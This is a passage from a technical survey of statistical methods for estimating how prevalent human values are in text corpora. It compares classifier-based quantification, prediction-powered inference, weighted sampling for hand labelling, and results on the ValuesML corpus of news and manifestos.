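Their method averages probabilities from a classifier tuned for calibration. They trained a logistic regression with different settings and kept the version with the lowest calibration error on held-out texts, instead of the one with the best F1. They compared this method with the plain count, ACC, Platt scaling, reweighting, and averaging probabilities from a classifier tuned for F1. As a baseline, they reused the share of positives in the annotated sample.

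On both datasets with extrinsic labels, the calibrated average had the lowest mean error at both sample sizes, and ACC did worse than the plain count. On the news articles, the calibrated average was significantly better than most of the other methods. The exceptions were Platt scaling at 500 labels, and reweighting and the F1-tuned average at 2,000. No method was clearly best on the datasets with intrinsic labels. On all four datasets, the plain count did worse on average than the baseline, which doesn't use the classifier.

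Card and Smith then removed tweets according to their labels, so that positive tweets made up between 45% and 80% of the test data, compared with 62.5% of the training data. ACC was far more accurate than averaging when these proportions differed a lot, but not when they were close.

The natural differences in their datasets were mostly small, which limits what the main results show. A calibrated average stays close to the annotated share, so it is fairly accurate when the difference is small, whichever assumption is true. An auditor who compares forum posts with a preference dataset may face a much larger difference.

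### Whether value labels fit the argument

Most value labels are extrinsic. The *ValuesML* experts applied guidelines to finished sentences, regardless of what the writer cared about. Text that a model writes on instruction is less clear. If a developer tells a model to write answers that appeal to fairness, the value precedes the text. But prior probability shift holds only if the model, instructions and topics are also the same in both datasets.

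One difficulty with assuming covariate shift is that the annotation function can change. Card and Smith say that treating it as constant is a simplification, but a reasonable one for trained annotators. Suppose 10% of texts mention crime, and annotators mark 40% of those as expressing security. If new guidelines raise this to 70%, these texts' contribution to prevalence rises from 4 to 7 percentage points, although no text has changed. No correction based on the old labels can detect this increase. An auditor can define prevalence by the old guidelines, but then can't compare the result with an audit that used the new ones.

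Another difficulty is that the classifier can give different kinds of text the same score. Suppose it gives 0.55 both to posts about pay disputes, 80% of which express fairness, and to complaints about referees, 30% of which do. If the annotated sample has equal numbers of each, 55% of texts with that score express fairness, so the classifier looks calibrated. In a corpus where 90% of the texts with that score are complaints about referees, only 35% express fairness. Annotators would give each text the same label as before, so this is covariate shift, yet the average of the calibrated scores overestimates how often fairness appears.

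*Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (Tasche, 2022) shows that this problem is general. Under prior probability shift, the texts within each class have the same distribution in both datasets, so the classifier's scores and labels within each class do too. Covariate shift in the texts usually doesn't carry over to the scores. It is guaranteed to carry over for any new mix of texts only if the score is as informative about the label as the whole text. A classifier meets this condition if its score determines the probability that annotators would apply the label to each text, which is much stricter than being calibrated on average.

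The loss is greater when the auditor turns scores into labels. Under covariate shift, the auditor can get the wrong prevalence by multiplying the share of texts labelled positive by the classifier's precision on the annotated sample, then adding the positives that sample would predict among the rest. In Tasche's example, a single numerical feature is higher for positives, which make up 30% of the original data, and the feature is much higher on average in the new data. With his figures, the true prevalence in the new data is about 76%, but this method gives about 63% with a threshold of 0.5.

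Reweighting does not use the value classifier. The auditor estimates how much more common each kind of text is in the audited corpus than in the annotated sample, and weights the human labels accordingly. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) includes this among the valid estimators under covariate shift. In the earlier example where disputes at work made up 5% of one collection and 20% of another, labelled disputes would get a weight of 4 and the rest a weight of 0.84, which gives the correct prevalence of 9.6%. Weighting also reduces precision, so 1,000 labelled conversations give an estimate about as precise as 680 would without weights.

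In real text, the auditor doesn't know which differences matter and has to estimate the weights from thousands of words. That may be why reweighting did only moderately well in Card and Smith's tests. Reweighting also can't help with kinds of text that are missing from the annotated sample.

### Which methods won in comparative tests

Most benchmarks create prior probability shift by design. Schumacher and colleagues drew their training and test sets by label, so the cases within each class stayed the same while prevalence varied. Their 40 datasets were mostly tables of numbers and categories, such as census records and measurements of wine. With two classes, four methods had average errors between 5.1 and 5.7 percentage points:

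- Friedman's method, which is close to ACC with the threshold set at the annotated prevalence
- Median Sweep
- PACC
- DyS, which sorts scores into bins and looks for the mix of the two classes that best matches the corpus

Basic ACC was off by about 14 points. Median Sweep was the most accurate on most datasets, but it failed badly on one with only yes-or-no features.

The ranking changed with three to five classes. EM and the version of PACC that solves for all classes at once put about 14% of cases in the wrong category, compared with 22% for Median Sweep and 35% for plain counting. Median Sweep had to treat each class as a separate yes-or-no question, then rescale the estimates to sum to 100%. An auditor with mutually exclusive categories, like Obi and colleagues' seven, should therefore estimate them together.

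González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, also tested six methods on other kinds of shift. They trained each method on 5,000 Amazon reviews, then used it to estimate the share of positive reviews in samples of 500. To change the mix of texts, they varied the proportions of book and electronics reviews. The table shows average errors in percentage points. In the last three rows, half of the training reviews were positive.

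| Change between training and test data | Plain count | ACC | PCC | PACC | DyS | EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence moves 50 points, same kinds of review | 16.7 | 8.8 | 16.1 | 3.9 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Product changes completely, same prevalence | 8.9 | 11.9 | 6.0 | 9.8 | 14.9 | 15.8 |
| Product mix moves 50 points, prevalence moves 25 | 8.3 | 2.9 | 11.1 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Product changes completely, prevalence moves 25 | 13.0 | 12.9 | 15.4 | 11.8 | 14.1 | 14.5 |

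EM was the best method in the first row but the worst in the second, where averaging was best. When the product changed completely and prevalence also changed, every method was off by at least 11 points on average.

These results don't settle the argument about values, because they leave out the case Card and Smith's argument concerns, in which a change in the mix of texts changes the prevalence. Books and electronics had the same share of positive reviews in each sample, so changing the product mix never changed the prevalence. Prevalence changed only when González, Moreo and Sebastiani drew reviews by label, which favours methods built for prior probability shift. In the other samples, the annotated share was already correct, which favours PCC.

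Another of their tests is closer to this case. They changed prevalence by adding or removing positive reviews of only one product, much as a corpus might gain appeals to fairness only in labour disputes. The methods that adjust for prior probability shift were less accurate than under pure prior probability shift. Plain counting and PCC were more accurate, but only because two of their errors partly cancelled each other.

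González, Moreo and Sebastiani also changed the number of stars that counted as positive, which is like changing the annotation guidelines. All six methods became less accurate as the definitions of "positive" diverged. No method stayed accurate under every kind of shift. They add that there is no general way to reliably identify which kind has occurred.

### What the wrong assumption costs

Wu and Resnick measured the resulting error in simulations with strong and weak classifiers. They compared the calibrated average with a mixture model, which, like DyS, finds the mix of the two classes' scores that best fits the new data. In the first two rows below, the original data had a prevalence of 20%.

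| What stayed the same | Classifier | True prevalence | Mixture model | Calibrated average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores within each class | Strong | 60.0% | 60.2% | 52.6% |
| Scores within each class | Weak | 60.0% | 60.5% | 23.9% |
| Share of positives at each score | Strong | 59.7% | 63.1% | 58.2% |
| Share of positives at each score | Weak | 33.4% | 98.0% | 33.3% |

Even the weak classifier gave an accurate estimate under the right assumption. The wrong assumption made the strong classifier's estimate off by 3 to 7 points and the weak classifier's off by 36 to 65. The choice of assumption therefore matters a great deal for value classifiers, which make many mistakes.

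Wu and Resnick then estimated the share of toxic comments on news stories on Reddit, Twitter/X and YouTube for each week of 2022. Crowdworkers labelled about 1,150 comments per platform from August 2021, and Jigsaw's Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, scored all the comments. Towards the end of 2022, the estimated share was higher on Twitter/X than on Reddit if the share of toxic comments at each score was assumed to have stayed the same, but lower if the distribution of scores among toxic and among non-toxic comments was assumed to have stayed the same. Sampling error was small compared with the gap between the estimates under the two assumptions. An audit that ranked datasets by how often a value appears could also get a different ranking depending on which assumption it made.

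Wu and Resnick got some evidence about which assumption was better when their classifier, Perspective, began giving many comments much lower scores in May 2022. After they rescored the labelled comments with the new version and recalibrated, the calibrated averages barely changed, but the mixture model's estimates fell sharply. Toxicity is unlikely to have dropped on all three platforms in the week the classifier changed, so the calibrated average was more believable. But the platforms had somewhat different calibration curves. A YouTube comment with a score of 0.5 was more likely to be toxic than a comment with that score on the other platforms, so using one platform's curve for all three would have distorted comparisons between them.

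### What unlabelled texts can reveal

Some score distributions are impossible under prior probability shift. The four-score classifier from the section on averaging gives a score of 0.6 to 30% of texts with the value and 20% of texts without it, so any mix of the two classes has between 20% and 30% of its texts at that score. If the audited corpus has 15% of its texts at 0.9, 40% at 0.6, 30% at 0.4 and 15% at 0.1, no prevalence can produce that distribution, because the share at 0.6 is above 30%.

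An auditor who ran ACC only at a threshold of 0.5 would get a plausible 60% and miss the problem. The estimate is 75% at a threshold of 0.25 and 25% at 0.75. An auditor can therefore run ACC at several thresholds and check whether the estimates differ by more than sampling error. Taking only their median, as Median Sweep does, hides this disagreement. An estimate that needs clipping to 0% or 100% can also be a warning sign.

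In *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift*, Vaz, Izbicki and Stern (2018) propose a formal test of the weaker condition described earlier, which concerns the classifier's outputs within each class rather than the texts themselves.

Passing such checks doesn't prove that the assumption holds. In an earlier example, a rise in the fpr led ACC to estimate 13.6% instead of 10%, and nothing about the count would have looked wrong.

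An auditor can also train a second classifier to tell the annotated sample from the audited corpus, as Card and Smith did to calculate weights for reweighting. If a capable classifier can't separate them, the mix of texts has probably changed little, and the annotated share is a good estimate provided the labelling standards are the same. If it can separate them, the mix has changed, but either kind of shift could be the cause. The value classifier's probabilities are least trustworthy for the texts that the second classifier most confidently assigns to the corpus, because those texts are least like anything the annotators labelled.

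Wu and Resnick suggest a check with two independent value classifiers. The auditor calibrates both on the same labelled texts, then applies the calibrated average and the mixture model to each. If the two classifiers' estimates agree under one method but not the other, the assumption behind that method is more plausible. But classifiers that misclassify the same texts can produce the same wrong estimate.

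### What only new labels can show

Labelling a few texts from the audited corpus can distinguish the two assumptions, which no number of unlabelled texts can do. In the two-score example, the auditor could label 20 random texts that score 0.8. About 16 should carry the value if the calibration curve has stayed the same, but only about 6 if the tpr and fpr have stayed the same. A count near 11 would fit neither assumption. Selecting texts by score doesn't bias this check, because the check concerns the share of positives at a given score.

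Wu and Resnick propose labelling a second sample, from one of the target datasets, to see which properties stayed the same. Those properties may also hold for other datasets collected in a similar way. Weekly datasets from one platform are more similar in how they were collected than a forum archive and a set of model-written answers.

New labels are also the only way to detect a change in how annotators label. The auditor can mix some texts from the old sample into the new batch without identifying them. If annotators marked security in 40% of the repeated crime stories the first time and mark it in 70% of them now, their standard has changed.

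Auditors who can label texts from the audited corpus may not need any assumptions about how it differs from the annotated sample. Card and Smith ran a simulation in which they knew the correct form of the model and only had to learn its weights. Even then, labelling a random sample of the target corpus and reporting the share of positives was more accurate than averaging the model's probabilities, whatever the number of labels. Vaz and colleagues prove that even if prior probability shift holds and the corpus is unlimited, no method can guarantee a squared error that shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the number of labelled texts. Labelling a random sample from the audited corpus achieves the same rate without assuming anything about the shift.

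## Correcting with labels drawn from the audited data

Estimates from hand labels on a random sample of the audited corpus need no assumption about shift, and the classifier's labels for the other texts can make them more precise. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gives a general method, known as PPI, for combining the two sets of labels.

### The estimate and why it is unbiased

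Let y be a text's human label, 1 or 0, and f the classifier's output for that text, either a label or a probability. The auditor runs the classifier on all N texts in the corpus and labels n of them, chosen at random. Then

PPI estimate = (average of f over the corpus) + (average of y − f over the labelled texts)

The second average measures the classifier's error on the corpus itself. If 30% of the texts in a corpus carry the value, the classifier with a tpr of 0.80 and an fpr of 0.05 gives a plain count of 27.5%. A typical labelled sample of 1,000 texts has 60 misses and 35 false positives, so the average of y − f is +2.5 points, and adding it to the plain count gives an estimate of 30%.

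The estimate is right on average for any classifier. The labelled texts are a random sample of the corpus, so f has the same expected average in both. The two averages of f therefore cancel and leave the expected average of y, which is π. For example, if a classifier marked every text positive, the first average would be 100%, and the second would be the share of positives among the labelled texts minus 100%. Their sum would be that share.

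This argument fails if the classifier learned from the labelled texts or if someone picked them for their content.

The variance has one part from the labelled texts and one from the corpus:

variance = (variance of y − f) / n + (variance of f) / N

The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this variance. With a corpus of millions of texts, the second part of the variance is negligible, so precision depends on how much the classifier's errors vary from text to text. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that survey statisticians already used this formula for averages, under the name "difference estimator".

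PPI also works when error rates differ between datasets, but each dataset needs its own labelled sample. In the earlier example of two datasets with a true prevalence of 10% and counts of 12.5% and 15.2%, the expected corrections are −2.5 and −5.2 points, so both estimates average 10%.

### When the classifier makes the estimate worse

An estimate from labels alone has a variance of π(1 − π)/n, so PPI helps only if y − f varies less than y. At a prevalence of 30%, PPI lowers the variance per label from 0.21 to about 0.094. With 1,000 labels, this reduces the standard error from 1.45 percentage points to 0.97. Reaching the same precision without the classifier would take about 2,200 labels.

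At a prevalence of 1%, PPI raises the variance per label from 0.0099 to 0.049, so the auditor would need five times as many labels to match the precision of labels alone. A random sample of 1,000 texts contains about 10 that carry the value and about 50 false positives. The number of false positives varies by about 7 from sample to sample, while the number of texts with the value varies by only about 3, and PPI adds the variation in false positives to the estimate. With these error rates, PPI is more precise than labels alone only when the prevalence is between about 6% and 82%.

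Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this by giving the classifier a weight λ:

PPI++ estimate = (average of y over the labelled texts) + λ × (average of f over the corpus − average of f over the labelled texts)

With λ = 1 this is plain PPI, and with λ = 0 it ignores the classifier. The variance is lowest when

λ = covariance of y and f / [ (1 + n/N) × variance of f ]

For a yes-or-no classifier and a large corpus, λ equals the classifier's precision minus the share of its negative labels that are wrong. λ is 0.79 at a prevalence of 30%, but only 0.14 at 1%, where most of the positive labels are wrong.

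Suppose the prevalence is 1%, and the labelled sample happens to contain 11 texts with the value (1.1%) and 65 that the classifier labels positive (6.5%). In the corpus, the classifier labels 5.75% of texts positive. Plain PPI subtracts the whole 0.75-point difference from 1.1% and estimates the prevalence at 0.35%. PPI++ subtracts only 0.10 points and estimates it at 1.0%.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) shows that the best λ reduces the number of labels needed by a fraction of about R², the squared correlation between y and f. For the classifier here, R² is 0.59 at a prevalence of 30% but only 0.10 at 1%, so PPI++ saves about 10% of the labels for the rare value.

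Their test on photographs of skin lesions shows the same limit. Only 1.8% of the photographs showed melanoma, and the best of three classifiers ranked a melanoma above a harmless lesion 83% of the time. Using it reduced the number of labels needed from 1,334 to 1,296. In another test, where about half the cells were of the type being counted and R² was 0.98, the number of labels needed fell from 785 to 306.

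Chen and colleagues also note that no asymptotically unbiased method can beat PPI++ when y and f are both yes-or-no. To save more with a random sample, an auditor has to use the classifier's scores. For example, the auditor can add the stricter threshold used earlier, which has a tpr of 0.60 and an fpr of 0.01, and sort texts into those above it, those between the two thresholds, and the rest. Estimating the share of texts with the value in each group raises the saving at 1% from 10% to 23%.

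The auditor has to estimate λ, usually from the same labelled texts, which can make intervals too narrow in small samples. *No Free Lunch* (2025) tested PPI++ on galaxy photographs and protein data, and found that its intervals contained the true value less often when λ was estimated from the same sample than from a separate part of the data.

### Double sampling

The design itself predates PPI. In double sampling, a cheap method with errors labels everything, and an accurate, expensive one labels a random subsample. Meertens (2021), in *Misclassification Bias in Statistical Learning*, compares ways of using such data for official statistics. One of them, the calibration estimator, takes the share of texts with the value among the classifier's positive and negative labels, and applies those shares to the whole corpus:

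estimate = (share labelled positive × precision) + (share labelled negative × share of those that carry the value)

The estimate multiplies the share of texts the classifier flags by the share of flagged texts that contain the value, then adds the same product for unflagged texts. At a prevalence of 1%, this is 5.75% × 13.9% + 94.25% × 0.21%, or 0.8% + 0.2%. For a large corpus and a yes-or-no classifier, the estimate is the same as that of PPI++, because λ, the weight PPI++ gives the classifier's output, is the difference between the shares of flagged and unflagged texts that contain the value.

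Meertens calculated the errors of each method with 1,000 labelled cases and a population of 300,000. The table gives the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) in percentage points.

| Method | Prevalence 50%, tpr 0.70, fpr 0.40 | Prevalence 2%, tpr 0.94, fpr 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain count | 5.0 | 2.8 |
| ACC | 5.0 | 0.60 |
| Labels alone | 1.6 | 0.44 |
| Calibration estimator | 1.5 | 0.36 |

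ACC did worse than labels alone in both cases, although it used the same labels. Meertens proves that, with enough labels, the calibration estimator has a smaller error than ACC unless the classifier is perfect. ACC uses the labelled sample only to estimate the classifier's error rates, and does not use how often the value appears in the sample. That is sensible when the sample comes from another dataset, but it wastes information when the sample comes from the audited corpus.

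### Labelling more of the high-scoring texts

When a value is rare, a random sample consists mostly of texts that almost certainly lack it. An auditor can instead sample high-scoring texts more often, record each text's probability of selection, and weight each label by the inverse of that probability.

Suppose the prevalence is 1% in a corpus of a million texts. The classifier labels 57,500 of them positive and 942,500 negative. The auditor labels 500 texts from each group and finds 70 with the value in the positive group and 1 in the negative group.

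| | Classifier's positives | Classifier's negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Texts in the corpus | 57,500 | 942,500 |
| Texts labelled by hand | 500 | 500 |
| Corpus texts per labelled text | 115 | 1,885 |
| Labelled texts with the value | 70 | 1 |
| Estimated corpus texts with the value | 8,050 | 1,885 |

The total is 9,935, or 0.99%. Without the weights, the share would be 71 out of 1,000, or 7.1%. The weighted estimate has a standard error of about 0.21 points, compared with 0.31 for a random sample of the same size. The best split is about 315 positives and 685 negatives, which lowers the standard error to 0.20 points. The variance per label is then 0.0040, 60% less than with random labelling.

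Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the classifier's misses. If the auditor had found no text with the value among the 500 negatives, the estimate would be 0.8%, and with two it would be 1.2%. A lower threshold therefore helps, even if it causes many more false positives. With a tpr of 0.95 and an fpr of 0.15, the best split has a variance per label of 0.0034, compared with 0.0049 for the strict threshold. For ACC, the strict threshold was better for a rare value because false positives caused most of the error, but here people check the false positives by hand.

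Every text needs some chance of being selected for labelling. If only the texts that the classifier marks positive were labelled, a fifth of the texts with the value would be missed, and no weighting could recover them.

A sample chosen for one value is also less efficient for estimating the others. For a value unrelated to the scores, labelling 500 texts from each group gives a variance about 1.8 times that of a simple random sample. An auditor measuring all 19 Schwartz values therefore has to choose between one random sample for all of them and extra labels for the rarest.

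### Design-based supervised learning

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, turn this into a general method for social scientists who use language models to label documents. They replace each document's label with

corrected value = g + (y − g)/q if a person labelled the document, and g otherwise

where g is a prediction of the human label and q is the document's probability of selection. The average of these values over the corpus is the prevalence estimate. It is unbiased for any g, provided that the researcher knows q and it is never zero.

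To get g, they train a second model that predicts the human label from the language model's label and other features of the document. This protects against the failure of plain PPI, because the second model can learn that a positive label from the language model means only a 14% chance that the value is present. To keep the predictions independent of the labels that correct them, they use cross-fitting, splitting the labelled documents into five parts and predicting each part with a model trained only on the other four.

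Egami and colleagues tested the method on existing social science datasets of about 500 texts each, with 100 human labels and the language model Flan-UL2. The table shows typical errors in the estimated share of each category, in percentage points.

| Task | Model's accuracy | Counting the model's labels | Human labels alone | Design-based method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 78% | 9.2 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
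| Emotion | 70% | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Toxicity | 57% | 34.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Hate speech | 36% | 10.1 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

The 95% intervals of the design-based method contained the true share in 94% to 96% of trials on these tasks. Intervals around the model's own counts contained it in 67% of trials for emotion and in fewer than 1% for misinformation, the task where the model was most accurate. The design-based method improved only slightly on human labels alone wherever the model performed poorly.

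An auditor can also use the corrected values as the outcome in a regression to estimate how prevalence varies with topic, source or language. Egami and colleagues did this with 10,000 bills from the US Congress, estimating how the probability that a bill concerned the economy varied with its sponsor's party, chamber and ideology. GPT-3 labelled 68% of the bills correctly, and the design-based method's estimates had about 14% less error than estimates from human labels alone.

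The method treats the human labels as the truth, so it can't correct for annotators who apply the guidelines inconsistently. It also needs the whole corpus to be available when labelling begins.

### Recent work on choosing which texts to label

Instead of using two groups, an auditor can give each text its own selection probability. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, explain that the best selection probability is proportional to the typical size of the classifier's error on texts of that kind. If the classifier's probability s is calibrated, that size is √(s(1 − s)). A text with s = 0.5 should then be about 11 times as likely to be selected as one with s = 0.002.

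The estimate can be far off when the classifier gives very low scores to texts that express the value. If the auditor samples 1 in 20,000 low-scoring texts, each miss in the sample adds 20,000 texts to the estimate, or two percentage points in a corpus of a million. The estimate remains unbiased, but it will usually be too low and occasionally far too high.

Li and colleagues show this with survey data on approval of a presidential candidate, using a model trained on few examples. Choosing people by the model's uncertainty gave less precise estimates than choosing them at random. To fix this, they mix the two sets of selection probabilities, using an estimate of the model's errors to set the proportions and allowing for mistakes in that estimate. The mixture did better than either method alone on the survey data.

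Language models can also state their confidence in each label. According to *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation* (2026), Gligorić and colleagues used these statements in 2025 to help choose which texts people would label. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), a study of the risks of annotating text with language models, includes a version of this approach in which a second model predicts where the language model will be wrong. The researchers select 10% of the texts uniformly at random and the rest in proportion to the predicted error.

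The study also includes a simpler strategy, which selects the texts with the lowest confidence. The other texts have no chance of being selected, so weighting can't remove the bias.

In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) choose texts to label one at a time and can retrain the classifier after each label. Each round's estimate combines the labels collected so far with predictions for the remaining texts, then adds the classifier's error on the newly labelled text, divided by that text's probability of selection. The final estimate averages the estimates from all rounds and is unbiased even though earlier labels influence later choices.

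On eight datasets, this adaptive method usually beat an older one that goes through the texts in a fixed order and decides whether to label each. But its extra adaptivity sometimes helped and sometimes hurt compared with plain PPI and simple random sampling. An auditor with a new, untested classifier could reasonably start with two or three score groups, which are easier to check.

### Intervals that include the labelled sample

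As with EM, an interval that leaves out the labelled sample's uncertainty is far too narrow. Suppose an auditor corrects the 27.5% count with 1,000 labels, then computes an interval by resampling only the million texts in the corpus and keeping the correction fixed at 2.5 points. This gives 30% plus or minus 0.09 points, but the correct margin is 1.9 points, about 22 times as wide. Meertens notes that some published work makes a related mistake, treating the small variance of a count from a large dataset as a sign of accuracy.

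The bootstrap can include both sources of uncertainty:

1. Draw documents with replacement from the labelled sample until there are as many as in the original, keeping all the labelled sentences of each document together.
2. Do the same with the corpus, or skip this step if the corpus is so large that its part of the variance is negligible.
3. Recalculate the whole estimate, including λ and any threshold chosen from the data.
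4. Repeat this a few thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the estimates.

The third step matters because choices made from the data add uncertainty. Sadinle, Bouyarmane and colleagues, in *Semi-Automated Estimation of Weighted Rates for E-commerce Catalog Quality Monitoring*, simulated estimates of how often Amazon's product pages contain errors. They resampled only the hand-checked products because the catalogue was much larger. The bootstrap intervals for their preferred method contained the true rate close to 95% of the time. Intervals from a variance formula contained it less often, probably because the formula ignored the choice of threshold.

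Resampling whole documents matters because classifier errors can cluster within documents, just as values do. A classifier that misreads the rhetoric in one manifesto may mislabel many of its sentences. With the earlier correlation of 0.1, labelling five sentences per document instead of 28 lowers the variance multiplier from 3.7 to 1.4. A thousand labels therefore give a more precise estimate when they come from 200 documents than when they come from 36.

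If the auditor sampled by score, the bootstrap has to resample within each score group. The bootstrap works poorly when a group contains very few texts with the value. In the earlier example, a single text among the 500 negatives accounted for a fifth of the estimate, and over a third of the bootstrap samples would leave it out. If there had been no such text, every bootstrap sample would give exactly zero for the classifier's misses. In these cases, the auditor should label more of the negatives or use an interval designed for small counts.

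### How many texts to label

The number of labels an auditor needs is the variance per label divided by the square of the target standard error. The table gives this number for a standard error of one tenth of the prevalence, using the classifier with a tpr of 0.80 and an fpr of 0.05.

| Method | Prevalence 30% | Prevalence 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 233 | 9,900 |
| Plain PPI | 105 | 49,200 |
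| PPI++ | 95 | 8,900 |
| Sampling by score, best split | 94 | 4,000 |

PPI++ gets nearly all of the benefit with a simple random sample when the value is common, but the choice of which texts to label matters far more than the formula used to correct the estimate when the value is rare.

To compare two datasets, the auditor adds their variances per label, v₁ and v₂. Following Chen and colleagues, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the usual 5% significance level requires

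labels per dataset = (v₁ + v₂) × (2.8 / d)²

If a value has a prevalence of 1% in one dataset and 1.5% in the other, this gives about 7,700 labels per dataset without the classifier, 6,700 with PPI++, and 3,100 with sampling by score. If five labelled sentences come from each document, with the correlation of 0.1 used above, the last figure rises to about 4,400.

In preference data, the auditor can label both answers in each sampled pair and apply the PPI++ formula to the difference between them. How many labels this saves depends on how well the classifier's differences match the human ones. Chen and colleagues point out that the match can be good even when the classifier is only moderately accurate on single answers, and poor even when its accuracy on single answers is high. The auditor can measure the match on a pilot sample of pairs before labeling the rest.

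## How the methods did on text labelled with human values

Most tests described so far used reviews, news topics or images. Yeste and Rosso compared the main methods on text that experts had labelled with Schwartz's 19 values. They checked each value's share of the whole corpus and also the differences between groups of documents, which earlier comparisons had mostly left out.

### The corpus and the classifier

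Yeste and Rosso used the English release of the *ValuesML* corpus. The organisers of the ValueEval'24 competition had machine-translated its news articles and manifestos from the other eight languages into English. The classifier was trained on 44,758 sentences. Yeste and Rosso set thresholds and measured error rates on 14,904 validation sentences from other documents, and compared every estimate with the experts' labels on 14,569 test sentences.

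Their main classifier averages the probabilities from three versions of DeBERTa, a language model that researchers often train for classification. One version reads only the sentence, a second also gets counts of certain categories of words, and a third also reads the two preceding sentences. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier has a macro-F1 of 0.284, about the same as the best competition entries that used the English text. Two entries that used the original languages scored 0.39 and 0.35. All these scores are far below the F1 of nearly 0.90 in Forman's demonstration, so value classifiers leave much more error to correct.

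### Totals for the whole corpus

The table compares the number of value mentions each method estimates with the number the experts marked. It also gives the average error in the share of sentences that mention a value. A value appears in about 3% of sentences on average, so an error of 0.3 percentage points is about a tenth of that.

| Method | Estimated mentions compared with the experts' | Average error per value (points) |
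|---|---|---|
| Count, threshold of 0.5 | −39% | 1.21 |
| Count, threshold tuned for macro-F1 | +28% | 0.94 |
| Count, prevalence-matched thresholds | +1% | 0.21 |
| Average of raw probabilities | +14% | 0.44 |
| Average of calibrated probabilities | 0% | 0.19 |
| ACC, prevalence-matched thresholds | +4% | 0.71 |
| PACC | −1% | 0.69 |
| EM | −2% | 0.63 |

Most competition entrants choose the threshold that gives the highest macro-F1. This leads to overcounting because F1 gives no credit for correctly leaving a text unlabelled. F1 can also be written as

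F1 = 2 × correct positive labels / (all positive labels + texts with the value)

Labelling one more text positive adds 1 to the denominator of F1 and, if the text has probability p of carrying the value, adds 2p to the numerator on average. F1 therefore rises whenever p is more than half the current F1. Lipton, Elkan and Narayanaswamy proved in 2014 that the best threshold for a calibrated classifier is half the best F1 it can reach. With a macro-F1 of 0.335, that threshold is about 0.17.

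Yeste and Rosso's tuning produced thresholds of 0.23 to 0.29 because the raw probabilities in that range were too high. Only 18% to 20% of the validation sentences with those probabilities carried the value, so a sentence that just reached the threshold was about four times as likely to lack the value as to carry it. The problem is worse for weaker classifiers. A classifier that gave every text the same probability would get its best F1 by labelling every text positive.

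Prevalence matching sets a separate threshold for each value so that the classifier assigns the value to as many validation sentences as the annotators did. For example, if the annotators marked a value in 3% of the 14,904 validation sentences, or 447, the auditor ranks the sentences by probability and puts the threshold just below the 447th. False positives and misses are then equally common on the validation data. The threshold stays fixed when the auditor moves to new text, so a corpus with more high-scoring sentences gets a higher count. Labelling the top 3% of the new corpus would always give a prevalence of 3%.

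Matching does not make the classifier better at labelling sentences. Macro-F1 was 0.336 with matching and practically the same with the tuned threshold, so the benchmark score did not show that matching gave the right total while the tuned threshold gave one 28% too high. Matching also needs few labels, since with only 50 annotated documents its total was typically within 4.4% of the correct one.

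Averaging the raw probabilities overestimated the total by 14%. Their expected calibration error was only 0.012, but that is 1.2 percentage points, which is large compared with an average share of 3%. Platt scaling removed the overestimate. ACC, PACC and EM also got the total nearly right, but their errors for single values were about three times as large as with matched thresholds. There was little bias left to remove, and these corrections added noise.

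The test was easy in one respect, because the validation and test sentences come from the same collection. Reusing each value's share of the annotated sentences was almost as accurate. The matched thresholds did much worse on single languages, which differ more from the whole sample. The total for a language was off by 16.5% on average and by up to 45%.

### Manifestos compared with news

In the experts' labels, 9 of the 19 values differ significantly in frequency between manifestos and news. The largest difference is in Universalism: concern, which covers equality and justice and is 10.2 points more common in manifestos. Universalism: nature and Security: societal are each 6.1 points more common in manifestos. Four values are more common in news, by at most 1.8 points.

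Yeste and Rosso measure how each method changes the size of such differences by plotting the estimated differences against the experts' and fitting a straight line through the origin. They call the line's slope the attenuation slope. On average, differences keep their size if the slope is 1, and a 10-point difference shrinks to 6 points if the slope is 0.6. The table also gives the slope for comparisons between pairs of source languages.

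| Method | Slope, manifestos and news | Average error, manifestos and news (points) | Slope, pairs of languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count, threshold of 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Count, threshold tuned for macro-F1 | 1.17 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Count, prevalence-matched thresholds | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Average of calibrated probabilities | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| ACC, prevalence-matched thresholds | 2.56 | 3.69 | 1.60 |
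| PACC | 2.99 | 5.29 | 1.73 |
| EM | 3.90 | 8.74 | 2.02 |

The calibrated averages gave the most accurate totals but shrank the differences between manifestos and news by a third. Yeste and Rosso fitted one calibration curve per value to all the validation sentences, about 90% of which come from news. If manifestos express a value more often for reasons the classifier can't detect from a single sentence, the calibrated average will be too low for manifestos and too high for news. These results agree with Card and Smith's claim that calibrated averages can give accurate proportions and with Forman's that they shrink contrasts.

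The errors in these averages also caused errors in the significance tests. Of the 13 differences that were significant in the calibrated averages, 5 were not significant in the experts' labels. Resampling documents measures only sampling error, so when the classifier biases a value's difference in one direction, the interval is narrow but centred on the wrong number.

ACC, PACC and EM made the differences 2.6 to 3.9 times too large. With ACC, the 10.2-point difference in Universalism: concern became 30.4 points. All of them assume that the classifier behaves in the same way on texts of the same class in both genres, but its error rates for this value were quite different:

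| | Manifestos | News |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 55% | 41% |
| False positive rate | 8.1% | 2.8% |

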